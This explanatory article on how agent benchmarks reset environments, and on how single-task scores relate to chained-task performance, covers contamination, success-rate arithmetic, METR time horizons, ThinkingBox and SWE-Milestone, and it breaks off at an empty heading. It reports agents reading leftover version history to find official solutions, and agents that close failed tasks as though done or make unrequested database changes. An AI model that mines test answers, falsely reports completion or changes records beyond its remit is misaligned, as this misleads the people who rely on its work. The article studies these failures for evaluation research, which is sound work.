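# Testing AI agents on linked tasks, and what single-task benchmark scores predict

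## What an agent benchmark measures, and what it resets

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as a shell command or a click in a browser, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. The loop continues until the model stops or time runs out. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare agents and to judge how much work they could hand over to them. Most agent benchmarks start every task from a fresh copy of its environment, but real work usually builds on earlier work. For example, someone writing a budget memo on Thursday uses Wednesday's spreadsheet, including any mistakes in it. How well scores on isolated tasks predict performance on linked tasks like these is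 an empirical question, and much of the research on it dates from 2026.

### The agent and the apparatus that tests it

A model cannot run a command by itself. It needs software, called an agent scaffold, that holds the model's instructions, describes the available tools, executes the model's requests and selects what stays in its limited context window as the job grows. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples, each closely tied to its maker's models.

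The evaluation harness is separate from the agent. It sets up the environment, passes on the instruction, records what happens, keeps the answers from the agent and scores the result. A company that uses an agent for daily work needs the scaffold but can do that work without the evaluation harness.

The literature uses "harness" for both the scaffold around the model and the software that runs the evaluation. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), some people call everything except the model a harness, while others use the word only for the part that runs the loop and call the instructions and tool descriptions scaffolding. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus an "execution harness", meaning the scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes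 the "agent harness" from the "evaluation harness". Without that distinction, "a better harness raised the score" can mean either that the agent improved or that the test changed.

Problems with a benchmark and a restrictive scaffold can lower a score at the same time. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. A researcher then found faulty grading and ambiguous instructions. The same model scored 95% after those problems were fixed and it was given a less restrictive scaffold. Any benchmark score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together, under one particular evaluation harness.

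### One task, from start to reset

Harbor, a framework from the team behind the Terminal-Bench benchmark, defines a task in the usual way, as an instruction, an environment and a test script.

1. The evaluation harness starts the environment, usually a container: a sealed-off system holding the files and programs that the task needs.
2. It gives the agent the instruction. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a suite of long tasks in Harbor's format, this text is the only specification that the agent sees.
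3. The agent runs commands, edits files and inspects intermediate results until it finishes or runs out of time.
4. The test script examines what the agent has left behind and writes a number to a reward file.
5. The harness discards the container, and the next attempt begins in a new one.

The agent should not be able to read the test script during step 3. In the older Terminal-Bench format, task authors sometimes copied the tests into the container image by mistake, and Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* lists preventing that error as one reason for the new format. A held-out test is test material that the agent never sees and that is used only for scoring.

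Agent benchmarks normally score the state of the environment rather than the agent's claims about it. If an agent says it has booked a flight, Anthropic counts the attempt as a success only if the reservation exists in the database. When a script can't judge the result, as with the quality of a memo, a person or another model grades it using a list of criteria called a rubric.

Agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next, so a careful tester runs each task several times. Pass@1 is the chance that an agent succeeds on one attempt at a task, and the single-task score is the average pass@1 over all tasks. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. An agent that succeeds three times in four has a pass@1 of 75%. If its attempts are independent, its pass^3 is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%.

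### Why testers reset, and how answers leak

The reset is useful because leftover files or exhausted memory can otherwise make several attempts fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents on office software, creates a new user account for each task and deletes it afterwards, so an agent that rearranges the columns of a list does not change the page for the next task.

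Leftover material can also give an agent an unfair advantage. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found Claude reading the version history that earlier attempts had left in the environment. This is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers where they can inflate a score.

Training contamination happens before the test, when a model trains on a benchmark's problems or their solutions. A model may have trained on SWE-bench, for example, because its problems come from public bug reports and their solutions are also public. Resetting the environment doesn't remove what the model retained from training. Fresh variants of the tasks help somewhat. Boisvert and colleagues generate theirs from numbered seeds, reserving seeds 0 to 9 for evaluation and leaving the rest for tuning agents.

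Contamination during the test happens when the agent obtains the answer while it works, from the web, a badly sealed container or traces of an earlier run. Resets limit this kind of contamination. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks of existing benchmarks one after another in a single session. In a pilot that they excluded from their results, a misconfigured container held the hidden history of a code repository. The agents learned on early tasks to look there for the official solutions, and their success rate reached 100% by the third task. The exploit never appeared when each task started afresh, because every reset erased what the agent had discovered. Removing resets to make a benchmark more realistic therefore requires sealing the environment more tightly.

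### What the reset takes away

Suppose a benchmark contains three office tasks. The agent must find last year's sales figures for four regional branches, build a spreadsheet that computes totals and growth from a set of sales figures, and write a one-page memo based on such a spreadsheet. When each task is tested separately, the benchmark's designer supplies correct figures for the spreadsheet task and a correct spreadsheet for the memo task. An agent that copies the northern branch's figure from the wrong year fails the first task but can still pass the other two.

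Suppose the same agent does the three tasks as a workflow, a set of linked tasks that serves one purpose. The spreadsheet correctly adds up a wrong number, and the memo reports growth in the north that never happened. All three products are wrong because of one mistake, which is called a carried error. The number of failures counted depends on whether the scorer checks the memo against the true figures or only against the spreadsheet. Unlike the isolated tasks, the workflow also gives the agent a chance to fix the mistake, since it can notice while building the spreadsheet that the northern figure looks odd and go back to correct it.

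A reset also removes useful knowledge from earlier tasks, such as which folder holds the sales reports and when the company's financial year ends. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of such knowledge with 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications. Each agent went through the same sequence of tasks twice, once keeping its saved notes and searchable history and once losing them after every task. Keeping them raised the score of the model Kimi-K3 from 22 to 74 points out of 100, and that of GPT-5.4 from almost zero to 15. Gains on ordinary work are probably smaller, because Huang and colleagues built their tasks around reusable knowledge and limited the agent's ability to look things up again. Even so, a single-task score can understate what an agent would do in continuous work, and we can't tell by reasoning alone which effect of a reset is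 larger.

### How tasks become linked

The spreadsheet and the memo are linked by a file carried over from one task to the next. Tasks in software projects are linked in the same way. In one scenario from *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), agents add features to the code of a single board game over five successive tasks, so a poor structure chosen at the start makes every later feature harder to add.

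System state links tasks less visibly. Settings, database records, installed programs and running processes persist from one task to the next, whether or not anyone intended it. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which links short desktop tasks, had to reject pairs in which the earlier task shut down a process without restarting it, because the later task might need it. System state also includes what the agent itself leaves behind. In one of Froger and colleagues' sessions, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts from an address book and stopped at 130 entries. The script stayed in the home directory, and the agent reused it on later tasks with the same limit.

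An agent can also have to divide its attention among several requests in one session, even when none depends on the result of another. As the conversation grows, old instructions remain alongside new ones. Siu and colleagues saw failed runs in which the agent kept working on the first request and barely began the rest, and others in which it took at most one action on a later request before declaring it done.

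An ordinary project mixes all of this, but an experiment may contain only part of it, and its result covers only that part. For example, checking inherited figures guards against a bad file but does little for an agent that has lost track of its fourth request. A long exchange also doesn't guarantee that its steps depend on each other. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, point out that a dialogue whose later prompts are fixed in advance is merely sequential, because nothing the system does early on changes what it is given later.

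### From single tasks to composed ones

Early suites tested small, separate actions. MiniWoB (2017) asked agents to click buttons and fill in fields on artificial web pages. WebArena (2023) moved to realistic websites and OSWorld (2024) to a whole desktop, but both still tested one task at a time. WorkArena (2024) had 33 simple tasks, such as filling in a form with values given in the instruction, on ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use for internal administration. Later that year, Boisvert and colleagues combined tasks of this sort into 341 longer workflows. For example, to take on a new employee, the agent creates a user account, orders a laptop and assigns the laptop to that user. Each workflow came in two versions, one with the steps spelled out and one as a ticket that refers the agent to the company's knowledge base. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved 42.7% of the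 simple tasks, 3.0% of the workflows with explicit steps and none of those that came as tickets, while people solved about 94% of a sample of the workflows. More demanding suites followed, including *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), where the best agent tested fully completed 20.6% of 108 long workflows. Harbor now supports tasks in several steps, in which an agent builds on its own earlier work.

### What a single-task score might overstate

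A benchmark that resets the environment before each task might overstate how often an agent would succeed on linked tasks. An agent that solves 80% of tasks from a clean start may solve fewer of them when it has to start from its own earlier work. This drop would be in addition to the risk of failure that accumulates when every task in a chain has to succeed.

A single-task benchmark might overstate one agent's lead over another. A buyer could still choose by its ranking if linked tasks lowered every agent's score by the same number of points. But if the drops differ, the buyer may pick the wrong agent, and agents with equal single-task scores may perform differently on linked tasks.

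An agent's average score can hold steady while its reliability falls, because its results can vary more from run to run, so that fewer tasks succeed every time. A firm that wants the same report each month cares about pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, because a good average doesn't help in a month when the report is wrong.

### Why the comparison has to be matched

GPT-4o's fall from 42.7% to 3.0% can't be attributed to linking alone, because the composed tasks in *WorkArena++* also require arithmetic, scheduling under constraints and reading charts. Some are deliberately impossible, to test whether the agent notices. An agent that misreads a stock chart would fail the restocking workflow even if it handled the links perfectly. Since the two scores come from different tasks of different difficulty, no calculation can show how much of the drop is due to linking.

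The best agent in Siu and colleagues' study completed 31% of the chains. They print a published OSWorld score beside that figure but warn that the two do not cover the same subset of tasks. Only 189 of the 361 eligible OSWorld tasks appear in a chain. The measures also differ, because a chain counts as complete only when every task in it succeeds.

A matched comparison removes these differences. The tester scores the same tasks by the same criteria, once alone and once inside a workflow or a shared session, and takes the difference for each task, so the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same in both conditions. Froger and colleagues did this with assistant tasks on a simulated smartphone and with repairs to real code repositories, in sessions of up to 40 tasks, and their results showed each of the three overstatements. Without resets, DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points on average,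 while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two points of their isolated scores. On one set of smartphone tasks, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro were practically tied in isolation, at 70.9% and 70.1%, but their scores diverged in the shared session. On the code repairs, GPT-5.4's average barely changed, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points.

But these tasks did not depend on one another, and the harness restored the repository to the correct starting version before each repair. The experiment is therefore evidence about shared sessions and leftovers such as the contacts script, and much weaker evidence about the spreadsheet and the memo. A paired comparison still seems possible when tasks truly depend on one another, as the successive code changes in the benchmark SWE-Milestone do. A tester can give the agent the same instruction and apply the same tests twice,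 once from a correct starting point and once from the agent's own earlier work. Froger and colleagues hold that such tasks rule out a paired comparison because each result depends on the agent's earlier changes, but the effect of those changes is what the comparison is meant to measure.

A matched comparison alone cannot explain a loss, because in a shared session the conversation is longer, the files are different and the agent may put in less effort, all at once. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others fixed, for instance by replacing the agent's faulty spreadsheet with a correct one just before it starts on the memo.

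## How success rates combine when tasks are chained

An agent that succeeds at nine tasks in ten will usually fail somewhere in a chain of ten, even if linking the tasks has no effect on its performance. Anyone who wants to show that linked work is harder for agents therefore has to work out first how much failure to expect from multiplying the single-task success rates.

### The product rule

For three tasks, the chance that the chain is complete, with every task a success, is

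P(all three) = P(1st) × P(2nd, given success on the 1st) × P(3rd, given success on both earlier ones)

and each further task adds a factor of the same kind. The rule is exact for any agent and any tasks. But a single-task benchmark supplies only the first factor. For the second task it gives the success rate from a clean start, while the formula needs the success rate among runs in which the agent itself got the first task right. Getting from one to the other takes an assumption about how failures relate to each other.

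The simplest assumption is that the tasks are independent, meaning that success on one doesn't change the chance of success on the next. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each task would then have a 59% chance of completing five in a row, a 35% chance of completing ten (0.9¹⁰), and a 12% chance of completing twenty.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how long a chain an agent can complete half the time. If each step succeeds with probability p, the length is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% and 138 at 99.5%. An increase of half a percentage point, which few single-task benchmarks could detect, doubles the length of the chain. The formula assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake.

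If task outcomes aren't independent, a 90% average success rate on single tasks is compatible with very different success rates for chains. With ten tasks per chain, the share of chains completed could be anywhere from 0%, if every chain contained exactly one failure, to 90%, if all the failures fell in one chain out of ten.

### Uneven difficulty and repair

In practice, failures tend to cluster in the same chains, because some jobs are harder than others. Suppose an agent succeeds at every task in half of its ten-task chains and at 80% of tasks in the other half. Its average success rate per task is still 90%, but it completes all of the easy chains and 11% of the hard ones. That is about 55% of chains overall, compared with 35% if every task had a 90% chance of success. An agent that has completed nine tasks is probably working on an easy chain, so its chance of completing the tenth is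 98%. This chance is higher because most of the hard chains have already failed, not because the agent has improved.

Differences in task difficulty raise the average completion rate across chains only if the hard tasks are concentrated in some of the chains. If every chain has five tasks with a 100% success rate and five with an 80% success rate, the completion rate is 33%, slightly lower than the 35% for ten tasks at 90%. A forecast for a workflow therefore depends on how difficulty varies between workflows as well as between tasks.

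Going back to correct an earlier mistake, such as the northern branch's sales figure, also raises the completion rate. If the agent repairs half its failures, the failure rate per task falls from 10% to 5%, and the agent completes ten tasks in a row about 60% of the time. A single-task score reflects corrections the agent makes before finishing the task, but not those it would make later.

### What carried errors do to the average

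Now suppose the agent succeeds at 90% of tasks until its first failure, and at only 50% afterwards, because it is working from bad files. It still completes the whole chain 35% of the time, since a single failure is enough to fail the chain, but its average task score falls. The second task has a 90% chance of following a success and a 10% chance of following a failure, so the agent succeeds at it 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time. By the tenth task the rate is 65%, and the average over all ten is about 76%.

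| Assumption about ten tasks | Whole chain succeeds | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, 90% each | 35% | 90% |
| Half the chains at 100%, half at 80% | 55% | 90% |
| Agent repairs half its failures | 60% | 95% |
| 50% success after a first failure | 35% | 76% |

Multiplying success rates lowers the chance of completing the whole chain, but it doesn't lower the average task score. If linking has no effect on the agent, each task succeeds as often in the chain as it does alone. So if the average falls by more than chance would explain in a matched comparison, linking has made the agent perform worse, perhaps because of carried errors, a long context or interference from other requests in the session. Testers have measured such drops on the code changes in SWE-Milestone and the everyday computer projects in HandsOffBench.

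This holds only if the evaluation harness gives the agent every task. If the harness stopped at the first failure and scored the remaining tasks as zero, the independent agent's average would be 59%, and the drop would come entirely from multiplying the success rates. The average can also stay the same when earlier tasks affect later ones, because repairs and useful knowledge from earlier tasks can make up for carried errors.

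### Failure at a constant rate

The product rule can also describe a single long task, if it consists of many steps that must all go right. The research organisation METR publishes the best-known data on how success falls with task length, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. It runs each agent on the tasks, typically six times each, and fits a falling curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

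Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. An agent with an even chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of any task squares the success rate. It makes no difference whether one counts an hour's work as one task or as six tasks of ten minutes.

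Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of t = T50 × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32 × T50. This is roughly a third of the 50% horizon because an agent with an 80% chance of completing one stretch has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% chance of completing three in a row. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

Ord's curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested by then, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes. Their ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures from that month as about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36, which is above Ord's value instead of below it.

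Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are made of many subtasks which all have to succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from early mistakes. The fit is weaker evidence about workflows, because METR's long tasks are coherent pieces of work, such as debugging a system in which each fix exposes a new problem. METR deliberately leaves out collections such as a thousand one-hour maths problems, which it counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

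### Why the failure rate seems to fall

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant failure rate and accepted a new analysis of METR's data that allows the rate to change during a task. The analysis uses a Weibull curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k), which is the half-life curve when k is 1 and has a falling failure rate when k is below 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

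The predictions differ widely away from the 50% horizon. On a task four times as long as its horizon, an agent with a constant rate would succeed 6% of the time, and one with k = 0.6 would succeed 20% of the time. On a task a tenth as long as the horizon, the figures are 93% and 84%. The half-life model therefore underestimates success on long tasks and overestimates it on short ones. Extrapolating to high reliability is risky with any of these curves. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull but puts the 99% horizon about twenty times further out, and Ord concludes that nobody knows which is right.

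Newer data also count against the 80% horizon being a third of the 50% horizon. Zhao (2026), *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's results and found that only one of 20 models in the newer release had an 80% horizon longer than a quarter of its 50% horizon, compared with 15 of 32 in the older release.

Part of the misfit may come from measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

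A curve can fall in this way even if agents don't become steadier as they work. In the earlier example with easy and hard chains, the success rate rose from 90% on the first task to 98% on the tenth, although no individual chain got easier. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proved that it is general. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve could come from tasks that each have a constant but different failure rate. It could even come from tasks whose failure rate rises as the agent works.

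METR's repeated runs show that an agent's success rate varies a great deal between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of them.

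Zhao also used repeated runs to check whether the failure rate falls during a task, and found no evidence that it does. For several leading models, the results suggested that it rises. But this interpretation assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, which cannot be tested with METR's data because they record only whether the agent finished.

### The same steps inside a longer task

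Zhao tested the assumption separately, using arithmetic in which every step can be checked. The model Qwen3-8B was given a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step, it had to multiply the running result by the next number in one list and add the next number in the other. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task with the same numbers. The first experiment used 100 such pairs and ran each task eight times. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

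Multiplying the success rates of short tasks can therefore give the wrong prediction for a longer one. If the two halves were equally hard, a success rate of 87% on each would give at least 76% for the whole, but Zhao's figures imply that the model got all 48 steps right in at most 22% of runs. The later steps were not harder in themselves, because when Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task with the correct starting value, its error rate returned to about the level of the first 24 steps done alone. Benchmarks give agents a similar fresh start when they reset the environment.

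Most of the loss on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, though they added only 144 tokens (words or fragments of words). On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, success on the shared half fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task doubled from 48 to 96 steps. Longer lists explained about half of that drop, and most of the rest appeared when the model had to produce more answers from the same lists. The drop was smaller, at 3.6 points, when Qwen3-8B solved sums that didn't depend on one another. These results all come from two fairly small models doing arithmetic in a single reply, so the sizes of these drops won't transfer to agents working with files and tools.

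Sinha and colleagues found that long tasks also become harder because a model sees its own mistakes. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had the plan and all the knowledge it needed. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes by turn 15.

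Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn by whether the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the turns went on, so errors carried forward in the total don't fully explain the decline. To find out what else caused it, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a set containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 because the context was longer. This drop was smaller for larger models, and those above 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy dropped further, even for the very large models.

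The most likely explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text the way it began, so a history full of mistakes leads to more mistakes. Deleting the history reduced the problem, but asking the model to check its answers did not fully solve it.

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The leading agents of 2026 also run on reasoning models, so seeing old errors is probably a smaller problem for them than it was for the chat models of 2025. However, Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, which is harmless when the task is to add one more number. An agent writing a memo has to refer back to the spreadsheet, and if the northern figure there is wrong, the memo will be wrong even if the agent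 reasons afresh. Zhao's two models were also reasoning models, and a longer task still lowered their accuracy.

### Twenty runs of the same task

Microsoft's ThinkingBox benchmark can be used to measure directly how far real failures are from independent. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), agents handle 507 requests in retail, travel, car insurance, banking support and office administration. A second model plays the customer or employee and reveals details only when the agent asks for them. At the end, the evaluation harness compares the database with the correct final state, so a missing or extra update counts as a failure. For 30 of the tasks, it also checks the agent's closing message.

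Each agent attempts each request 20 times, starting each time from a fresh copy of the records. The 20 runs are repetitions of a single task, not a chain, although Li and colleagues call the requests workflows. They report pass^k, a measure from tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark that also tests agents in conversation and checks the database afterwards.

In Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, published in August 2026, GPT-5.4 had the highest pass@1, at 65.36%. It passed 128 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs, giving it a pass^20 of 25.25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the runs independent, its pass^20 would have been 0.6536 to the 20th power, or about 0.02%, and it most likely would not have passed any task in all 20 runs.

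The paper has since added newer models, and Claude Opus 5 now leads with a pass@1 of 66.50%. It passed 241 tasks every time, or 47.5%, where equal difficulty would give 0.03%. It never passed 106 tasks. On the 160 tasks in between, its average works out at about 60%. (The paper now lists a pass^20 of 30.62% for GPT-5.4 because it uses a different estimator, which gives some credit for a task that the agent passed 19 times out of 20. Counts of perfect records avoid the problem.)

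| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

The first two models' pass@1 scores are level within the margin of error, but Opus 5 gets nearly twice as many tasks right every time. GPT-6 Astra scores seven points lower than GPT-5.4 on average but gets far more tasks right every time.

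Faulty tasks can't explain most of the clustering. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, so it solved at least 75 of the 106 tasks that Opus 5 failed in every run, which shows that those tasks are solvable. The simulated customers add some noise, since their wording changes from run to run and their replies occasionally include made-up facts. Two AI judges flagged 6% of these replies as unsupported, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged replies they checked.

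Opus 5's 47.5% applies to repeated runs of the same task, not to a long workflow. Clustering helps with repetition because an agent can often repeat a task it has done once, but a project usually consists of different tasks. For three tasks drawn at random from the 507, with no carried errors, the product rule gives 0.665 × 0.665 × 0.665, or 29%, however unevenly the failures are spread. Drawing all three from the same line of business raises this only to about 31%. For three runs of the same task, the chance is at least 47.5%. The product rule gives GPT-5.4 a 28% chance of completing a random chain, so the two models would perform almost equally there despite the large difference in their perfect records.

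ThinkingBox also suggests how hard repair would be if a later task did depend on an earlier one. In 81% of failed runs across 12 models, the agent changed at least one record and then closed the conversation as though the job were done. In 43% of failed runs, the database contained a change that nobody had asked for. The agent often had some warning, since most failed runs included a tool error or an unsuccessful search from which it never recovered. An agent that received only the finished records would not have that warning. To repair half the failures, as in the 60% example, it would have to check work that looked complete.

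## The same software tasks done alone and in sequence

Open-source software projects suit a matched comparison because their public records show which changes built on which, and testers can rebuild a correct version of the code from just before each change. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, used such records to give coding agents the same work in two conditions. In one, every task started from code written by the project's developers. In the other, the agent did the tasks in sequence, building each on its own earlier code. Leading models scored above 80% on the isolated tasks, but the best score in sequence was 38.03%.

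### From commits to milestones

Programmers save their work in commits, which are sets of edits recorded together. A single commit often makes a poor task because many commits only fix a typo. All the changes between two releases are too much for one task, and combining them hides how they depend on each other. Deng and colleagues chose a size in between, the milestone, which is a group of commits that together add or change one coherent piece of functionality.

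The milestones come from DeepCommit, a pipeline that combines LLM agents with conventional code analysis. It takes the commits between two releases and drops those that touch no program code, such as edits to documentation. For each remaining commit, it then finds the earlier commits that last changed the lines being edited. If commit B rewrites a line that commit A added, B depends on A. An LLM agent picks the commits that started a new theme and that a lot of later work depends on, usually fewer than 20 per project. Other agents group related commits around each of these, and a coordinating agent resolves overlaps so that every commit belongs to exactly one milestone.

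Each milestone inherits the dependencies of its commits. An agent also looks for dependencies missing from the line records, such as one milestone calling a function that another introduced. The result is a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from earlier milestones to the later ones that need them and never form a loop.

DeepCommit checks the graph by rebuilding the project in the graph's order, which can differ from the order the developers worked in. It applies each milestone's commits to the old release. When a commit doesn't apply cleanly, an agent repairs the graph, usually by adding a missing dependency. Each rebuilt version must compile, and its tests must run. DeepCommit runs the tests three times and discards any that give inconsistent results.

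The finished benchmark has 98 scored milestones with 109 dependencies between them. The milestones come from seven projects in five programming languages, including the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the search tool ripgrep and the chat application Element. Each project supplies 9 to 23 milestones. On average, the developers' solution to a milestone changes 570 lines in 27 files. A typical milestone would take a person an estimated one to three days.

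### Working from a queue

In the sequential condition, the agent works in a single copy of the project and reads its milestones from a queue. Each milestone appears once the agent has completed all its prerequisites. For each milestone, the agent reads a specification of about 1,350 words, changes the code, runs any tests it chooses and submits the result by tagging it in the version-control system. It cannot revise a submission, but it can still repair the same code while working on later milestones.

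The tag makes the evaluation harness copy the code into a separate container and run the scoring tests there while the agent starts its next task. Half-finished edits for that task therefore can't affect the score. The instructions don't mention any feedback from this scoring, so the agent has to find its mistakes by testing its own work.

In the isolated condition, the agent gets the same specification and faces the same tests, but the harness supplies correct starting code for the milestone.

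A milestone appears to count as complete once the agent submits it, so a faulty milestone unlocks the next ones just as a correct one does. The agent therefore receives every task, and multiplying success rates can't explain a fall in its average score.

### How a milestone is scored

Some tests fail before a milestone and pass once the developers' solution is in place. These check the new functionality, and an average milestone has 17 of them. Other tests already pass beforehand and must go on passing. An average milestone has 6,218 of these. For each milestone, Deng and colleagues calculate

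Recall = fixed / required

Precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

Score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where "required" is the number of tests for new functionality, "fixed" is how many of them the agent gets to pass, and "broken" is how many previously passing tests now fail. The added 1 keeps precision defined when an agent fixes nothing and breaks nothing.

Suppose a milestone has 10 required tests, and the agent fixes 8 of them but breaks 3 others. Recall is 8/10 (80%), precision is 9/12 (75%), and the score is 77%. If the agent had broken 30 tests instead of 3, precision would be 9/39 (23%) and the score would fall to 36%, even though the agent had added just as much new functionality.

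The benchmark's overall score is the average of the seven project scores, each of which is the average of the scores for that project's milestones. Deng and colleagues also report how many milestones the agent fully resolved, meaning that every test of both kinds passed.

### The two conditions compared

They tested 12 models in four scaffolds. These are some of the results in sequence:

| Model and scaffold | Score | Precision | Recall | Fully resolved |
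|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenHands | 38.0% | 37.3% | 55.2% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 36.3% | 37.8% | 56.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 29.6% | 29.6% | 47.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT 5.3-Codex, Codex CLI | 28.9% | 27.8% | 49.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 24.3% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 13.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro fully resolved the most milestones, 13.37%, but delivered only about a third of the new functionality on average. The milestones that agents resolved were mostly early ones with few prerequisites. (The lay summary in the conference listing for *EvoClaw*, the benchmark's earlier name, mistakenly gives 13% as the share of projects completed, rather than milestones.)

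Working longer did not reliably raise agents' scores. OpenHands lets an agent take up to 3,000 steps per milestone and resumes interrupted sessions automatically. GPT 5.3-Codex worked more than twice as long in OpenHands as in OpenAI's own scaffold but scored slightly lower.

Deng and colleagues do not include a table of scores for tasks done alone. Their charts and text show results for tasks done alone and in sequence for GPT 5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude models including Sonnet 4.6, and for Gemini 3 Flash on at least one project. We therefore don't know how much each of the 12 models' scores fell when the tasks were done in sequence, and the headline figures of 80% and 38.03% may not come from the same model in the same scaffold.

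The largest drop was on scikit-learn, where Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on isolated milestones and 21.1% when it did them in sequence. On Element, Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, scored higher when given correct starting code than any model did when working in sequence, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

### New features arrive while old ones break

When agents did the milestones in sequence, they scored lower on later ones and on those with longer chains of prerequisites. The later milestones don't seem to be harder in themselves. The running total of scores flattened in sequence, but when each milestone started from correct code, it rose in almost a straight line, which means agents did about as well on the late milestones as on the early ones.

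Deng and colleagues then plotted recall and precision separately. For the stronger models, total recall kept rising in nearly a straight line, which means they were still adding new functions late in the project. Total precision levelled off for every model. Their explanation is that agents can still write new code but can't keep the old code working, so unrepaired breakages pile up and each new milestone starts from a worse codebase than the last.

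In *EvoClaw*, Deng and Chen project the trend by fitting the curve y = a(1 − e^(−bx)), where x is progress through the milestones and a is the level at which the running total would stop rising. They estimate this level at about 45% for Opus 4.6 and infer that extra iterations would not let even a strong agent finish a project. This is weak evidence for a ceiling, because the formula assumes one and the longest project has only 23 milestones. A curve that rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit might fit just as well.

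Within each scaffold, models that read and searched more tended to score higher. Agents that repeatedly edited the same files without running tests scored worst. GPT 5.2-Codex rarely ran tests and scored below the general-purpose GPT 5.2, but Gemini 3.1 Pro ran tests more than most models and also did poorly. With so few models, it is hard to tell whether any of these habits affected the scores.

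### Tracing a broken test

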